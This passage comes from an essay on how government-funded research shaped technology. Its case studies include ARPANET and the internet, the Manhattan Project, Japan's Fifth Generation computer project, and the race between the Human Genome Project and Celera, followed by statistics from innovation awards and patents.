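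Firms also helped bring prices down by improving their designs and competing for customers, so prices would probably have fallen eventually without Apollo or Minuteman. But there were almost no private sales in 1962. Without the two programmes, manufacturers would have had to make the first large batches at their own risk, or wait until they could make the circuits more cheaply.

### From ARPANET to the internet

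Paul Baran at RAND and Donald Davies at Britain's National Physical Laboratory separately developed packet switching in the 1960s. In this method, a computer divides a message into short blocks, or packets, and the network sends each one towards its address by whatever route is free. Telephone networks of the time instead kept a line open between two callers throughout a call. Baran wanted a military network that could survive a nuclear attack, and he tried to interest AT&T, the obvious company to build one. AT&T's engineers did not think it would work, and the company turned him down.

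The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) had a more practical reason to try packet switching. It wanted to connect the computers it was paying for at universities and companies across the country. ARPA had opened a computing office in 1962 under J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted computers to help people think and create as well as calculate. By 1965 the office was spending $15 million a year, far more than other agencies spent on computing research. Robert Taylor, who took charge of the office in 1966, made networks a priority.

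A private contractor, Bolt Beranek and Newman, built the switches for the new network, ARPANET, and the first sites joined in 1969. Universities and firms developed the software. Engineers often built things before anyone had a theory of how they should work, and the problems they met became new subjects for research. After a successful demonstration in 1972, people at the sites began to treat ARPANET as a utility like the telephone system rather than an experiment. Email was one of its unexpected results.

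In the 1970s Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn developed what is now known as TCP/IP, a common set of rules for passing packets between networks with different internal designs. ARPA supported this work too, and ARPANET switched to TCP/IP in 1983. The National Research Council credits ARPANET's community of early users with giving TCP/IP a lead over competing approaches.

This history partly counters Mingardi's objection that ARPA's network spending was simply defence spending. The Defense Department paid, but Licklider's office worked on general problems in computing rather than a particular weapon. Its managers wanted, and got, a network that researchers could use for many purposes. Mingardi is right, though, that they had not planned the commercial internet.

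The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency, extended networking to many more universities through NSFNET, which began in 1986 with six research centres and a speed of 56 kilobits a second. By 1991 it had 16 hubs and ran at 45 megabits a second, about 800 times as fast, according to Analysys Mason's *This year marks the 30th anniversary of the fully commercial internet*. The NSF relied on a university consortium called Merit to run the network in partnership with IBM and the telephone company MCI.

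NSF let academic networks use its backbone network for free but barred commercial traffic. According to Living Internet's *NSFNET*, NSF first loosened this rule in March 1991, when it admitted companies' research arms that took part in open scholarly communication. Sources disagree about when NSF began allowing other commercial traffic. Curran (2015), in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, recalls significant changes in both 1991 and 1992.

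Because NSF banned business traffic from its backbone, companies that wanted to carry such traffic had to use another route. In 1991 three commercial networks set up their own exchange to pass traffic directly to one another. The ban thus encouraged private investment, whether or not NSF intended it to. NSF closed its backbone on 30 April 1995, and private networks took over.

At a workshop, Stephen Wolff, who ran NSF's networking division, distinguished between commercialising the internet and privatising it, according to the IETF's *Commercialization of the Internet summary report*. Commercialisation meant letting businesses use the network and sell services on it, while privatisation meant ending the federal government's role in providing or subsidising it. By these definitions, commercialisation was well under way before privatisation in 1995. In its 1997 policy on electronic commerce,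 the US government asked the private sector to lead.

The World Wide Web, which drew the general public to the internet, also came from public institutions. Tim Berners-Lee invented it at CERN, an intergovernmental physics laboratory in Europe. Mosaic, the browser that made the Web easy to use, came from an NSF-supported centre at the University of Illinois, where its co-author Marc Andreessen was a student. *Evolving the High Performance Computing and Communications Initiative* (National Research Council, 1995) describes Mosaic as an entirely unexpected result of the federal computing programme. Private firms then turned the Web into a mass market.

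### Who invented the internet?

In July 2012 President Barack Obama said that government research had created the internet. In *Who Really Invented the Internet?*, Gordon Crovitz (2012), a columnist and former publisher of the *Wall Street Journal*, called this an urban legend and gave Xerox full credit. Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto (PARC) hired Taylor after he left ARPA, and its researchers developed Ethernet, a way of connecting computers, in the 1970s. Crovitz cited a history of PARC by the journalist Michael Hiltzik, in which Robert Metcalfe, one of Ethernet's inventors, explains in 1973 that Xerox needed to connect networks more urgently than the government did.

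Hiltzik replied within a day in *So, who really did invent the Internet?* (Los Angeles Times, 2012). He wrote that his book supported the opposite conclusion, that the internet had its roots in ARPANET. Techdirt's *WSJ Still Hasn't Corrected Its Bogus Internet Revisionist Story* reported that Cerf and Xerox itself had also rejected Crovitz's account.

Hiltzik also wrote that Taylor was proud of ARPANET's place as the internet's forerunner. But Peter (2012), in *FYI*, quotes Taylor as saying he believed the first internet was the one PARC created in about 1975, when it connected its Ethernet to ARPANET using a set of rules called PUP. Taylor's claim gives Xerox a share of the credit for joining networks together. It doesn't support Crovitz's conclusion, however, because ARPANET was the government's network.

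Crovitz also pointed out that the commercial Web began to boom just as the government left in 1995. The timing fits his view that private firms were better at spreading the technology, but it is poor evidence that the government had been holding the internet back. Firms had already been exchanging commercial traffic for years, and publicly funded institutions had produced both the Web and Mosaic.

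### Would firms have built an equivalent network anyway?

Firms would almost certainly have built large computer networks. AT&T had already built a national telephone system, and most of its telecommunications research had civilian purposes, with little influence from the Cold War. In 1962 it installed the first commercial digital transmission system, which carried 24 calls on one line at 1.5 megabits a second. NSFNET did not reach that speed until 1988. Xerox had its own way to join networks by the mid-1970s, and the commercial exchange of 1991 is evidence that private networks could agree to connect without a government order.

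It is much less certain that firms would have built one open network that anyone could join. In a single network of 1,000 computers, 499,500 pairs of computers can communicate. If five companies run separate networks of 200 computers each, only 99,500 pairs can, about a fifth as many. Customers would therefore be better off if the networks joined.

A company with a much larger network than its rivals might still refuse to connect with them, because connecting would make their service almost as useful as its own and give customers one less reason to choose the larger network. Small networks of similar size, like the three that set up the 1991 exchange, have more to gain from connecting. Those three also already used TCP/IP, which public money had helped to develop and spread.

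Xerox's experience is another reason for doubt. Gilmore (2012), in *XEROX/PUP and Commercialization*, quotes a passage from Hiltzik's book saying that the company's lawyers kept the PARC team "on a very short leash." Almes (2012), in *FYI*, argued that Xerox's corporate style would have doomed the idea if it had stayed inside the company, and that the close connection with universities and laboratories made a large difference.

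IBM held back two of its own inventions in the same period. Its researchers pioneered the relational database, which stores information in linked tables, but IBM was slow to sell it because it would have competed with the company's existing database products. Researchers at Berkeley developed the idea further with NSF money, and several new companies sold relational databases before IBM did. IBM also conceived RISC, a simpler kind of processor, but nobody commercialised it until DARPA had paid for more research at Berkeley and Stanford.

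An open network might have developed without this state support. Other firms or another government might have taken up packet switching later, and customers might have pressed the owners of closed networks to connect them. But an open network would probably have come later, because AT&T, Xerox and IBM each could have pursued the idea but had a business reason not to.

### How long research took to become an industry

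In a 1995 report, the National Research Council made a more general argument with a chart that became known as "tire tracks" because of its appearance. Each row follows one technology over several decades, with separate lines for university research, research in firms, and products on sale. Arrows show where people or ideas moved between them. The product line turns solid green when annual sales reach a billion dollars, according to the Computing Research Association's *Tire Tracks Chart w Explanation* (2015). The first version covered nine of these billion-dollar industries, and the 2003 revision covered 19.

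In 1995 the National Research Council estimated that a major idea took at least 10 years, and more often 15, to go from first research to commercial success. Some technologies took longer. In the 1960s researchers used defence money to develop the basic methods for shading three-dimensional images, but consumer products did not use them until the 1990s. Serious work on speech recognition began in the early 1970s, and the first successful program for recognising continuous speech on a personal computer came out in 1997.

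Delays like these add to the problem that Nelson and Arrow described. Suppose a firm wants a return of 10% a year and expects a discovery to be worth $1 billion in 15 years. At that rate, the discovery is worth about $239 million today. If the firm can capture only 20% of the benefit, its share is worth about $48 million, before allowing for the chance of failure.

In *Innovation in Information Technology*, the National Research Council (2003) concluded that industry had not done all the necessary research for any of the technologies in the chart. Firms had the first idea for some, including RISC and relational databases, but publicly funded researchers did essential work on all of them.

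This is strong evidence that public research was common in the history of computing, but weaker evidence that it was necessary. The Council's committees chose the examples, and the 2003 chart was meant to illustrate government-sponsored research. A chart of successful industries also leaves out public projects that failed, such as most of Japan's Fifth Generation computer project in the 1980s, so governments cannot use it to estimate how often new research programmes succeed.

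The 10-to-15-year figure has the same limitation because it describes only research that succeeded. The National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020) gives no single figure in its newest version of the chart and states that the time from basic research to commercial impact varies widely. Some ideas now reach the market quickly because venture capitalists and large technology firms are ready to fund them. Neural networks took decades and became widely useful only after researchers had better algorithms, more data and much faster computers.

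The National Academies claimed more modestly in 2012 that innovation would continue without federal research money, but that industry would have far fewer new ideas to draw on. The four histories above fit this claim better than the claim that industry could not have managed alone. Bell Labs, Texas Instruments and Fairchild made two of the most important inventions in electronics without government direction, although a protected monopoly funded Bell Labs.

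Firms also paid most of the cost of turning research into products. The National Research Council cites an estimate that research makes up less than a fifth of the cost of bringing a new product to market in the United States. The rest goes to prototypes, factories and marketing. Computer manufacturers spent about 80% of their R&D budgets on development between 1976 and 1995. Companies that sold federally funded inventions such as core memory had to build the factories and find the customers themselves.

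## When have government-run projects won technology races, and when have they lost?

The American atomic bomb project, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the Human Genome Project each had government money, an officially approved goal and a rival. The bomb project tested a working bomb two and a half years after the president authorised full-scale plants. The Fifth Generation project built the machines it had planned but found very few customers for them. The Human Genome Project reached a draft of the human genome at about the same time as a private company, Celera, and later finished the sequence.

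### The Manhattan Project

An atomic bomb needs enough of a material whose atoms split and cause other atoms to split. By 1941 physicists knew of two candidates. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so it is very hard to separate. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so it has to be made from ordinary uranium in a nuclear reactor. Martin and Halina point out in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that the project could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, which left it mainly with engineering problems.

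Nobody knew what it would cost to engineer an atomic bomb. In November 1941 a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton estimated that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, and that plants to separate it would cost $50 million to $100 million. The three separation plants the government eventually built cost about $1 billion.

In May 1942 the project's scientific leaders recommended pursuing the rival methods of making bomb material side by side. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), an official history, counts four of them, where Nelson counted five, probably because he treated two types of reactor separately. One method was the reactor. The other three separated uranium-235 by using the fact that its atoms are slightly lighter:

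- Gaseous diffusion pumps uranium in the form of a gas through barriers full of microscopic holes, which the lighter molecules pass through a little more easily.
- Electromagnetic separation sends charged particles through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more.
- A centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier molecules move outwards.

The Army took over construction that summer. In September it put the project under Leslie Groves, an engineer who had managed the building of the Pentagon. He and his colleagues dropped the centrifuge in November because vibration kept breaking parts of Westinghouse's model. They decided to build the remaining plants at full size without first testing them in pilot plants. Groves told the scientists in Chicago, who were arguing over reactor designs, that even a wrong decision was better than none. On 28 December 1942 President Roosevelt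 approved the programme, then itemised at $500 million.

The government paid for the Manhattan Project, directed it and was its only customer, but private firms carried out most of the work. Stone & Webster built the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of the film company Kodak, ran it. Union Carbide ran the gaseous diffusion plant. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington.

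DuPont was a reluctant contractor. It told Groves that nobody yet knew whether a chain reaction would work, and that mass production of plutonium by 1945 was possible but unlikely. It was also still sensitive to accusations that it had profiteered in the First World War. The company accepted a fee of one dollar above its costs, offered its patents to the government and promised to leave the bomb business after the war. On 1 December 1942, Groves told it to begin design and construction. The next day, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, at a power of half a watt.

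No firm would have made that investment for a commercial return. The government covered the costs, so DuPont did not have to believe that the reactors would work in time.

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the spending by site up to the end of 1945.

| Part of the project | Spending ($ million) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion plant, Oak Ridge | 512 | 27% |
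| Electromagnetic plant, Oak Ridge | 478 | 25% |
| Thermal diffusion plant, Oak Ridge | 16 | 1% |
| Rest of Oak Ridge | 183 | 10% |
| Plutonium works, Hanford | 390 | 21% |
| Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bombs | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Materials, heavy water and overheads | 167 | 9% |

One estimate puts the Manhattan Project's total cost at $1.89 billion. The Department of Energy's figure is about $2.2 billion, and the two may count different items. In its most expensive year, the project used about 0.4% of US GDP, which Lawfare equates to $100 billion a year today. More than four fifths of the money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, so the project was mostly a vast and very risky manufacturing programme rather than a laboratory research effort.

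Skipping the pilot plants caused a lot of trouble. The electromagnetic plant needed so much copper for its magnets that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead. When the first section started up in late 1943, its vacuum tanks leaked and its magnets shorted out, and Groves shut it down. By the end of February 1944, the next section had produced only about 200 grams of uranium, of which 12% was uranium-235. Meanwhile, nobody could make a good enough barrier for the gaseous diffusion plant, and Los Alamos had warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as previously estimated.

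Groves responded by using the methods in sequence, so that partly enriched uranium from one plant became the raw material for another. The third plant used thermal diffusion, which Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the Navy, had developed outside Groves's project. The method separates uranium in tall columns heated on one side and cooled on the other. The Navy had kept paying for Abelson's work even though Roosevelt had excluded it from the bomb project and the project's scientific leaders had decided in 1942 that his method would take too long.

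Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, heard about liquid thermal diffusion, a method of enriching uranium, from Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, in April 1944. Groves then gave a contractor 90 days to get 2,142 columns running. The method survived because a second branch of the armed forces was willing to pay for it, as happened with Jay Forrester's Whirlwind computer a few years later.

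The chain of plants worked, although the electromagnetic plant alone required almost 22,000 workers by the spring of 1945, according to the Department of Energy (2013). The project tested a plutonium bomb on 16 July 1945. In August the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki.

### Germany's uranium research

Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission in 1938, and the Americans feared that Germany was ahead. But according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the German programme never got past the laboratory and had foundered by mid-1942. The United States learned this only late in the war, so for most of the race it was hurrying to beat a competitor that had largely stopped.

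German army officials concluded in early 1942 that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and they handed the research to a civilian council. The scientists continued on a small scale, with separate groups competing for the same scarce materials. A reactor needs a material that slows down neutrons, and German physicists had mistakenly rejected graphite after testing impure samples. They relied instead on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which sabotage and bombing put out of action in 1943. Compton chose graphite in 1942 largely because he could not get enough heavy water, and Fermi's graphite tests were going well.

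Governments led both projects, so government leadership cannot explain why one succeeded. The American government committed far more money and tried several methods, and its factories were beyond the reach of enemy bombers. It also had more of the scientists it needed, because many of Europe's leading physicists had fled to the United States in the 1930s, as Martin and Halina describe.

Allies could use one another's results. According to the Nuclear Museum, the chemical company ICI and the University of Birmingham did important early work on gaseous diffusion in Britain. The Quebec Agreement brought British research into the American project in 1943. The Soviet Union got research results through spies and tested its own bomb in 1949. Secrecy, which Congress wrote into law in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, delayed the spread of the technology by a few years at most.

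### Does the Manhattan Project tell us much about AI?

People who want governments to control AI and people who want governments to build it faster both cite the atomic bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and lists the early development of transformative technologies as one of the four areas those lessons cover. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI.

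In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are misdirecting policy. She accepts one similarity, that a few individuals can make decisions that put millions of people at risk. But voters choose the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, and Congress can remove a president from office, while the heads of AI companies answer to investors. Governments also guard nuclear weapons closely and build in protections against unauthorised use, whereas AI companies make money by distributing their products widely and quickly.

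Groves had one customer, who wanted a few bombs and did not want them sold to anyone else. A government that ran AI development the way Groves ran the bomb project would be well placed to keep a system secret but would have little practice in running a service for millions of people.

Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in how easily rivals can catch up. The Modern War Institute argues that governments can intercept bomb material far more easily than they can restrict AI chips, and that AI companies publish detailed accounts of their methods. A government that won a race to build an advanced AI system might therefore keep its lead for less time than the United States kept its monopoly on the bomb.

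Martin and Halina, writing in about 2019, thought that only a wealthy state, and probably only one at war, would put that much money into a single technical project. AI companies have since shown that private investors will too. Tooze, in *Against historic normalization*, treats this as the main difference between the race for the atomic bomb and the race for AI. He cites a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. An American government that wanted to slow AI down would have to worry about causing a crash.

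### Japan's Fifth Generation computer project

In the late 1970s, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) helped five electronics companies develop better ways of making memory chips. The companies already sold chips and knew roughly what their customers wanted, and by the mid-1980s Japanese firms dominated the world market for memory. MITI then set a more ambitious goal for Japan, which was to invent the next kind of computer rather than catch up with IBM.

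The ministry announced its plan at a conference in Tokyo in 1981. The first four generations of computers had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and then very dense chips. The fifth was meant to reason from stored knowledge and communicate with people in ordinary language. One target was a translation program with a 100,000-word vocabulary and 90% accuracy.

In 1982 MITI set up a research institute, ICOT, to run the project under Kazuhiro Fuchi, a government computer scientist. Japan's main computer makers lent it researchers and built its hardware under contract. The project ran for ten years and cost about ¥54 billion (more than $400 million), nearly all of it from the government.

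Fuchi based the whole project on logic programming. In an ordinary program, the programmer lists the steps the computer should take. In a logic program, the programmer supplies facts and rules, and the computer searches for conclusions that follow from them. Given the facts that Ann is Bob's mother and Bob is Carl's father, and a rule that the parent of a parent is a grandparent, the computer can conclude that Ann is Carl's grandmother. Each step of this kind is a logical inference. Computers of the time managed perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 inferences a second, and ICOT aimed for between 100 million and 1 billion.

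It planned to reach that speed with special hardware. ICOT and the companies first built desk-sized machines designed to run logic programs, then large machines in which hundreds of processors worked at once. They also wrote a new programming language, KL1, and an operating system for them.

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, co-wrote a 1983 book warning Americans about the Japanese challenge. He and Howard Shrobe later assessed the results in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993). They reported that the machines had reached about 150 million inferences a second, within the planned range, and praised the system for writing parallel logic programs. But the project had produced only demonstrations of possible uses. The computer makers lost interest because their customers saw no useful applications and few programmers used logic languages.

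Cheap general-purpose processors were overtaking specialised machines in the same years. Companies that sold personal computers and workstations could spread a processor's design cost over a very large number of sales. If a new processor costs $50 million to design, a company that sells 1,000 specialised machines has to recover $50,000 from each, while one that sells 10 million ordinary processors has to recover $5 from each.

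Large sales of ordinary processors also paid for frequent new designs. If a specialised machine starts out five times as fast as an ordinary one, and ordinary processors double in speed every 18 months, the advantage disappears in about three and a half years. A project that takes four years to produce its next machine falls behind before finishing it. Programmers also found ways to run logic programs efficiently on standard processors.

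In 1992 MITI offered the Fifth Generation project's software free to anyone, including foreigners (Andrew Pollack, "'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation," *New York Times*, 1992). A follow-on project rewrote KL1 to run on ordinary computers, which was sensible but amounted to giving up on the special hardware.

"Lost generation" is a little harsh. The project trained researchers who went on to work in Japanese firms and universities, and it advanced the theory of concurrent programs. One of its theorem-proving programs settled several open questions in algebra. These are reasonable results for a research programme, but they fell short of the new computer industry that MITI had promised.

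### The American response

Japan's 1981 announcement alarmed other governments. Britain started the Alvey Programme, and the European Community started ESPRIT. In the United States, DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. *Strategic Computing* (2002), the standard history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, puts the initiative's cost at about $1 billion over ten years, more than twice what Japan spent.

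DARPA also wanted intelligent machines, but it contracted the work out to universities and companies instead of running a central laboratory. The contractors worked on chips, computer designs and AI software, and DARPA planned to combine the results in three military applications. The Army would get a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and the Navy a system to help commanders plan battles. DARPA intended these applications to advance the research by showing which problems mattered.

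None of the three met the goals of the original plan. The self-driving vehicle, built by the defence company Martin Marietta, followed roads at low speed in demonstrations but had trouble with shadows and changes in the light. DARPA ended that part of the programme in the late 1980s. Roland and Shiman conclude that the initiative failed to produce machine intelligence, although parts of it succeeded.

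Some of those parts had lasting influence. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used DARPA money to build their own experimental vehicles. In 1989 one of the researchers, Dean Pomerleau, described a neural network that learned to steer from a person's driving. The initiative also paid for speech recognition research, including Sphinx, a Carnegie Mellon program that could recognize continuous speech from people whose voices were new to it. DARPA had competing teams test their programs on the same recordings to show which methods worked better. AI researchers still measure progress in much the same way.

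DARPA also made bad bets on hardware. It was an important early supporter of Thinking Machines, which built computers with thousands of simple processors and went bankrupt in 1994. Workstations displaced the specialised AI computers made by American companies, just as they displaced ICOT's machines. But DARPA had supported many designs, including the earlier research at Berkeley and Stanford behind the RISC processors used in those workstations.

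Neither programme achieved its stated goal, and the commercial winners were firms that made general-purpose computers. The programmes differed mainly in what remained afterwards. ICOT had tied nearly everything to one style of programming, while DARPA had funded work that did not all depend on the same idea. This fits the earlier calculation about parallel attempts, in which five teams gain much less when they all rely on one scientific assumption.

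DARPA had more than twice as much to spend as ICOT, and American researchers could move easily into a large computer industry. ICOT might have looked better with either advantage.

### The Human Genome Project and Celera

The human genome is a sequence of about 3 billion chemical units called bases. In 1990 the US National Institutes of Health and Department of Energy began a project to read all of it in 15 years for $3 billion. Britain's Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, became another major funder, and 20 centres in six countries contributed. In 1996 the main centres agreed to post new stretches of sequence online within 24 hours.

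In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the company that made the leading sequencing machines announced a new firm, soon named Celera, which they expected to sequence the genome in three years for a few hundred million dollars. Celera planned to charge drug companies and universities for access to its database, and to patent some genes. Its parent company also sold the same new sequencing machines to the public project, so it profited from both sides of the race.

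Sequencing machines could read only about 500 letters at a time, so both sides had to break the DNA into fragments and put the results back in order, but they did so in different ways.

The public project first broke the genome into pieces of about 150,000 letters and worked out where each belonged on the chromosomes. Then it cut each piece into fragments, read them and used their overlaps to reassemble the piece. This took a lot of preparation, but a mistake in one piece could not spread to the rest of the genome.

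Celera skipped the map and shredded the whole genome at once, then read both ends of each fragment. It knew roughly how long the fragments were, and therefore how far apart each pair of readings should be, which helped its computers arrange them. The method was faster but riskier, because about half of the human genome consists of sequences that appear in many places, and a computer can easily join two stretches that look alike but belong far apart. Venter had used the method on a bacterium in 1995, and Celera and its academic partners used it on the fruit fly before completing the human draft.

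Both methods read each part of the genome several times. If readings fall at random and cover the genome *c* times on average, they miss a fraction of about e⁻ᶜ. Celera's own readings covered it 5.11 times, which would leave 0.6% unread, or about 17 million letters, if they fell at random.

*The Sequence of the Human Genome* (Venter et al., 2001) reports that Celera also used the public data, cutting the public sequence into 550-letter segments and adding them to its own. This raised the average coverage to about eight times, with the public project supplying more than a third of the total. If only chance determined which letters were missed, about 0.03% of the genome, or 1 million letters, would remain unread at that coverage. The real gaps were larger because repeated sequences cause more trouble than chance does.

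Leaders of the public project argued in 2002 that the segments overlapped so neatly that they carried the public project's assembly into Celera's result. If so, Celera had not shown that its method could work alone on a human genome. Celera's scientists rejected this, and in 2004 they published an assembly made only from their own readings. The method worked, and later sequencing projects widely adopted versions of it. But in 2000 Celera could fall back on the data the public project released each day, while the public project could not do the same with Celera's data.

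Competition from Celera probably sped up the public project. Within months of Celera's launch, the project's leaders moved the planned finish from 2005 to 2003, and in 1999 they moved the target for a rough draft up to the spring of 2000. Faster machines were arriving anyway, so some of this speedup would have happened without a rival.

On 26 June 2000 President Bill Clinton announced at the White House, with Venter and the public project's leader Francis Collins beside him, that both teams had completed a first survey of the genome. The announcement was in effect a negotiated draw, and both drafts still had many gaps. The two teams published their results in the same week of February 2001, and the public project declared its sequence finished in April 2003. By then Celera, which had been trying to sell data very similar to what the public project gave away, had turned to developing drugs,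 and Venter had left.

The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that producing the public draft of the human genome cost about $300 million worldwide, roughly the same as the figure usually given for Celera. Accounts of the race to sequence the genome often unfairly compare Celera's figure with the public project's entire $3 billion budget, which makes the public project look ten times as expensive. That budget also covered maps, new technology, the genomes of other species and research on ethics over more than a decade. Celera's figure, meanwhile, leaves out the cost of the public data that the company used.

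Coral's *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence* proposes the Human Genome Project as a better model for AI than nuclear weapons. The project is an attractive example of openness and international cooperation, but its scientists knew how much DNA they had to sequence, while AI developers have no comparable endpoint.

### What happened to the genes that Celera held?

Some genes were briefly available only from Celera. Academics could access the data for free for non-commercial research, but companies had to pay, and nobody could redistribute it. Once the public project had sequenced a gene, anyone could use its version freely. All of these genes were public by 2003, so Celera's restrictions lasted two years at most.

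In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams studied how restrictions on a discovery affect later work. She identified 1,682 genes that Celera had sequenced by 2001 and the public project had not, and compared them with genes that the public project sequenced in the same year. For each gene, she counted the scientific papers linking it to a human trait or disease and the genetic tests that patients could buy.

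By 2009, the average Celera gene had about 1.2 such papers, compared with about 2.1 for the others. Commercial tests existed for 3% of Celera genes and 5.4% of the others. After adjusting for differences between the two groups, Williams estimated by several methods that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%. The gap lasted long after the restrictions ended.

The public project may have sequenced the more promising genes first, in which case Celera's would have attracted less research anyway. To test this, Williams checked how much scientists had published about the genes before 2001. She also followed the same genes over time and found that research on them increased once they became public. A gene's importance does not change when a second team sequences it, so this is good evidence that the terms themselves mattered.

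Williams compared what happened to Celera's genes with what would have happened if they had been free from the start. Without Celera, however, some of them might not have been available until 2002 or 2003. Her estimate therefore shows the harm from Celera's terms, but not that science would have been better off without the company. A full account would also have to include how much, if at all, the race sped up the public project.

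The result also does not apply to every kind of intellectual property. Bhaven Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found no significant effect of patents on later research. One possible reason is that patent holders have to publish what their patents cover, while Celera controlled access to the data itself. The Bell patents discussed earlier held back some later inventions, so the effect of patents evidently depends on the terms and the industry.

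### What separated the winners from the loser?

| | Atomic bomb | Fifth Generation | Human genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the target known in advance? | Yes: a bomb that explodes | Partly: a speed target, but no clear idea of what users would want | Yes: about 3 billion letters in order |
| Did anyone besides the state have to buy the result? | No | Yes: computer makers and their customers | No for the public project, yes for Celera |
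| Could rivals use each other's findings? | Allies could; others needed spies | Yes, ICOT published its work and gave away its software | Celera could use public data, but not the reverse |
| Main rival | A German government programme | Firms selling general-purpose computers | One private firm |
| Result | A bomb in 1945 | Working machines without a market | Joint drafts in 2000, public finish in 2003 |

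Having a known target helped the Manhattan Project and the Human Genome Project, because their managers could tell whether they were getting closer and could spend more money to finish sooner. Those targets, a working bomb and a complete genome, were also what the funders wanted. ICOT, which ran Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, met its own precise target for inferences per second, but reaching that speed did not make a computer useful.

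The cases divide more clearly by whether a project needed outside buyers. The Army did not have to sell the atomic bomb, and the public genome project gave its results away. MITI could pay for a computer but could not make businesses choose it over a cheaper one that ran the software they already owned. Celera, a private company, failed in much the same way, so the problem was not limited to governments.

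Openness does not explain which of these projects won. The bomb project kept its results secret and the genome project published them daily, and both succeeded. ICOT shared its work freely, but its rivals had little use for it. Williams's results suggest that sharing may matter more for what happens after a race than for who wins it.

This analysis rests on three famous cases, and it is easy to find an explanation that fits so few. The bomb project also took place during a war and had several times as much money as ICOT. Only the genome race set a government project directly against a firm with the same goal, and it ended nearly in a tie. The bomb race was between two governments, and ICOT lost to an industry that was mostly trying to build other things.

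Concorde fits the idea that governments struggle when they need outside customers. Britain and France built a supersonic airliner that flew as planned, but only their own national airlines bought it for regular service. The Superconducting Super Collider, an American particle accelerator, fits the pattern less well. It had a clear design and needed no commercial buyers, yet Congress cancelled it in 1993 after its expected cost had risen to about $12 billion.

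## What do the statistics say about publicly funded research and breakthroughs?

Case histories can show that a government paid for a particular invention, but not how often that happens or what an extra dollar of public research money would buy. Researchers have looked for answers in lists of prizewinners, patent records, grant scores and government budgets. Some count the inventions with public funding somewhere in their history. Others use accidents in how governments hand out money to compare people who received more with people who received less.

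### Award-winning products

Since 1963 *R&D Magazine* has given awards each year to what its juries and editors consider the 100 best new products. Winners include the cash machine in 1973, the fax machine in 1975 and the liquid crystal display in 1980. In *Where Do Innovations Come From?*, Block and Keller (2008) identified which organisations had developed each of the 1,200 winners from 12 years between 1971 and 2006.

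| American winners | 1971 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 97 | 88 |
| Developed by private firms only | 83 (86%) | 27 (31%) |
| Developed by a Fortune 500 company working alone | 38 | 2 |
| Developed with a public or nonprofit partner, or by a recent spinoff with federal support | 14 | 61 |

Many of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, closed or shrank their research laboratories after the 1970s. Federal laboratories took their place in the awards, winning about 35 a year, usually in partnership with firms or universities.

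Block and Keller also found that 41 of the 1975 winners and 77 of the 2006 winners had federal funding. They probably understated the increase, because their test for 1975 was looser. For that year, they counted a private firm as federally funded if at least 1% of its revenue came from the government, whichever part of the company received it. For 2006, they looked for money that went to the unit responsible for the product.

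The rise came even though the federal share of American R&D funding was falling. Block and Keller's explanation is that federal money had earlier gone mostly to weapons and space, and secret weapons weren't eligible for a contest for products on sale. In the 1980s the government began to support commercial technology more directly, partly through SBIR, the small-business grants that Mingardi criticised. Firms that had received SBIR money won about a quarter of the American awards in the 2000s.

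The main weakness of the study is its rule for assigning credit. If a firm worked with a federal laboratory, Block and Keller counted the product as public or mixed, however much of the work the firm did. One 2006 winner from the Oak Ridge laboratory had 14 partners, including large and small companies. The blogger José Luis Ricón objected to this rule in Nintil's *Where do innovations really come from?* (2016), and also to the treatment of firms with SBIR grants. The government funded those firms, but they chose the projects and did the work.

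Ricón recounted the 2006 awards and found 53 private winners, 27 public and 27 mixed. These figures are rough, since they add up to more than 100. His private group also includes a dozen foreign winners, and without them about 40 American products would count as private instead of 27. He didn't recount the 1971 awards, but his rule, which classes more winners as private, could only raise that year's total of 83, so the number of private winners would still have declined. He also pointed out that Mazzucato had described the 77 winners as "fully dependent" on federal research support, which Block and Keller did not claim.

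Organisations nominate their own products for the awards, and federal laboratories came under pressure from the 1980s to show commercial results, so part of their rise among the winners may be due to entering more products. The juries also treated the fax machine the same as a better laboratory instrument, so the count is a poor measure of breakthroughs.

### Patents that draw on federal research

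Fleming, Greene and colleagues, in *Government-funded research increasingly fuels innovation* (2019), examined US patents by American inventors since 1926. They counted a patent as relying on federal research if the government owned it, if it acknowledged federal support, or if it cited a patent or scientific paper that did. The share of patents that met this definition peaked at 30.0% in 2011 and was 28.2% (45,220 patents) in 2017.

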